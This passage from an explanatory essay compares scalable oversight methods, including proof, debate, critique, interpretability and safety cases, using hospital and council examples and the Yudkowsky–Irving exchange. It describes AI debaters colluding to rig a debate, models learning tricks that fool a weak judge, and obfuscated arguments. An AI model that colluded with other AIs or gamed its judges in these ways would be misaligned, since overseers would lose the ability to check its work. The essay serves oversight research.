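|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Exact claims about software or mathematics | Holds against every prover | Specification, checker, model of the machine | Careful work on the specification, and computing power | Proofs about 123 software libraries |
| Debate | Anything with two sides to argue | None in practice, only measured averages | The judge, and debaters that really compete | Several speeches and a verdict for each claim | People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the test by Carro and colleagues |
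| AI-written critique | Anything, but best when the judge can check the objection | Measured averages | A critic better than the judge, and a judge who checks | One critique and a verdict for each claim | Helped three of five pairs in the test by Elasky and colleagues |
| Recursive reward modelling | Work that people can judge with help | None | Every earlier helper | Training helpers at each level | Estimates of 9% to 52% for the related scheme that Engels and colleagues studied |
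| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Tasks where the supervisor is usually right | None | The way the model generalises | Judgements on easier cases | A judge that solved 66.7% trained a model to 72.6%, as Kenton and colleagues found |
| Reading the reasoning | Plans and motives that the model writes down | None | A match between the text and what drives the answer | Low | Useful, but weakening |
| Interpretability | What the network represents, including its aims | None so far | Tools that find everything important | Access to the weights, and expert time | Three of four teams found a planted aim |

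Proof is the only one of these methods whose guarantee does not depend on how capable or honest the AI is. Researchers measured the others with particular models and judges, and a stronger or more hostile AI could make the results worse. This is also true of questioning between ordinary language models. Sedoc and colleagues based their version on interactive proofs, but they say the formal guarantees do not carry over.

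The hospital should therefore insist on a proof for its patch. Most of the extra work is in writing the specification, and there seems to be little reason to accept weaker evidence about whether the patch loses allergy records when stronger evidence is available. For the council, a proof would cover little beyond the arithmetic in the report. Its best options are debate and critique, and it can check the AI's motives by reading its reasoning and using interpretability tools. None of these methods would justify adopting the policy just because the AI recommends it.

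### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Irving

People disagree about how much worse those figures would get with far stronger AI. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, at the ILIAD III conference. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything.

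*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns stating a belief while the other showed how strongly he disagreed by the height of his hand. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Resolution's plans, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

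Yudkowsky explains his pessimism in *The Problem*, a statement he co-wrote (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). He and his colleagues argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals of its own, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They illustrate how fast AI can improve with the board game Go, in which it went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Overseers who cope well with an AI slightly better than themselves might have very little time before they face one that is vastly better.

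His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* raises two objections to oversight itself. The first is that people could not check a plan powerful enough to make the world safe from dangerous AI, because they could not foresee its effects. The second is that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code well enough to cooperate. Two AIs debating in front of a judge could then arrange the debate between themselves.

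Irving accepts some of this. He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years and that the right time to slow down is now. Of scalable oversight he said, "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." In his own example from Go, a program that trains against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model that trains against a weak judge could likewise learn tricks that work only on that judge.

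Irving differs on whether people can do anything about it. He thinks the problem breaks down into particular obstacles that researchers can find and study before superintelligence exists. One is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes came across it while running debates between people about physics problems. She had fixed several other flaws in the method but could not fix this one. Researchers can now state it mathematically and test new methods against it on paper. Resolution is working on six areas at once and needs only a few of them to succeed. Irving also expects AI to speed up the theory, because a computer can check a proof.

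He also does not think the first attempt has to be perfect. If a model behaves well enough as it passes the human level, it might help train a better-behaved successor, and each generation could move closer to good behaviour. He does not know whether any current method works like this, and he thinks a method that starts slightly wrong could also move further from good behaviour.

In online comments, Irving partly answers the worry about debaters. He argues that if the two are copies of the same model, and one can see the other's thoughts or context, neither should be able to hide anything from the other. This addresses secrets but doesn't stop the debaters from cooperating. Rewards like those in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where one side gains what the other loses, discourage cooperation during training, but nobody has shown that this would hold for a superintelligence. Irving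 also points out that most experiments since Barnes's have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, so the encouraging results on debate don't show that the problem has gone away.

On present evidence, Yudkowsky is right that nobody should rely on debate to check advice from a superintelligence, and Irving would probably agree. Irving has the better case for continuing the research, because if a method fails on paper, nobody needs to try it on a dangerous system. Neither of Yudkowsky's objections affects the hospital's proof. Even two AIs that cooperate perfectly cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem. But his first objection limits how far proofs can help, because a plan to protect the world from dangerous AI is much more like the bus report than the patch.

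### Combining the methods

Paul Christiano, another co-inventor of debate, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Several imperfect checks can be better than one. If three checks each have a 40% chance of catching a bad piece of work and fail independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one catches it. But checks that rely on the same AI judge are unlikely to fail independently.

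Proof and critique combine well because they have different weaknesses. A critic can detect a bad specification, which a proof cannot do. The hospital could ask a critic for one concrete case that the specification allows but the staff would hate. The critic might find that the patched program could keep every allergy record but move it to a screen that nobody opens. A nurse would see the problem at once, without trusting the critic or reading any formal text. The hospital could then add a requirement and ask for a new proof.

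By Irving's argument, the best critic is a copy of the AI that drafted the specification, with access to everything the drafter saw. But a copy will tend to make the same honest mistakes, which is a reason to use a different company's model. The hospital can use both, since one critique costs little, and it should collect their verdicts separately. When Carro and colleagues had panels of three identical AI judges discuss a question, judges that were alone in being right gave in 26% of the time, compared with 18% for judges that were alone in being wrong. In mixed panels, judges that were alone in being wrong gave in more often.

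The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest a way for the hospital to test a critic before relying on it. The hospital could take 80 old specifications, plant a flaw in half of them, and see whether the critic tells the flawed ones from the rest better than the staff do alone. It should also watch whether the staff check the critic's objections or just repeat them. If the critic and the drafter disagree about something that no single example can settle, the hospital could hold a longer debate and have several people judge it separately and vote.

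This evidence can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) outline one for training superintelligent AI. They argue that debate could make training reward the right behaviour if combined with guarantees that the model explores enough during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. The case is incomplete because nobody has a full solution to obfuscated arguments, but readers can see what is missing.

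The hospital's safety case for the patch could be much shorter.

| Claim | Support | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The patch never loses a saved entry | Formal proof, accepted by two checkers | That the database and disks behave as the proof assumes |
| Everything else works as before | Formal proof against the old program | That the old program was right |
| The specification says what staff need | Two critics, and examples that nurses and doctors checked | Cases that nobody thought of |
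| Staff see the allergies in time | A trial on one ward | How staff behave on busier wards |

Each entry in the last column needs a person responsible for it and an event that would reopen the question, such as a new database or a report of a missing allergy. Some industries also set a numerical limit on risk. Engels and colleagues mention that US rules require nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The hospital could estimate how often disks fail, but it has no sound way to estimate the chance of a case nobody thought of.

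In a safety case for the bus policy, almost everything important would be in the last column, including the passenger numbers, the effect on traffic and the value of cleaner air. Bias is a particular danger there. Irving warns that systematic human bias can undermine debate even before the debaters' behaviour is considered, and councillors who already want free buses will find the report convincing. Unlike the hospital, the council can tolerate being wrong for a while. It could decide what result would count as a failure, then make a few routes free for six months and count the passengers and cars itself.
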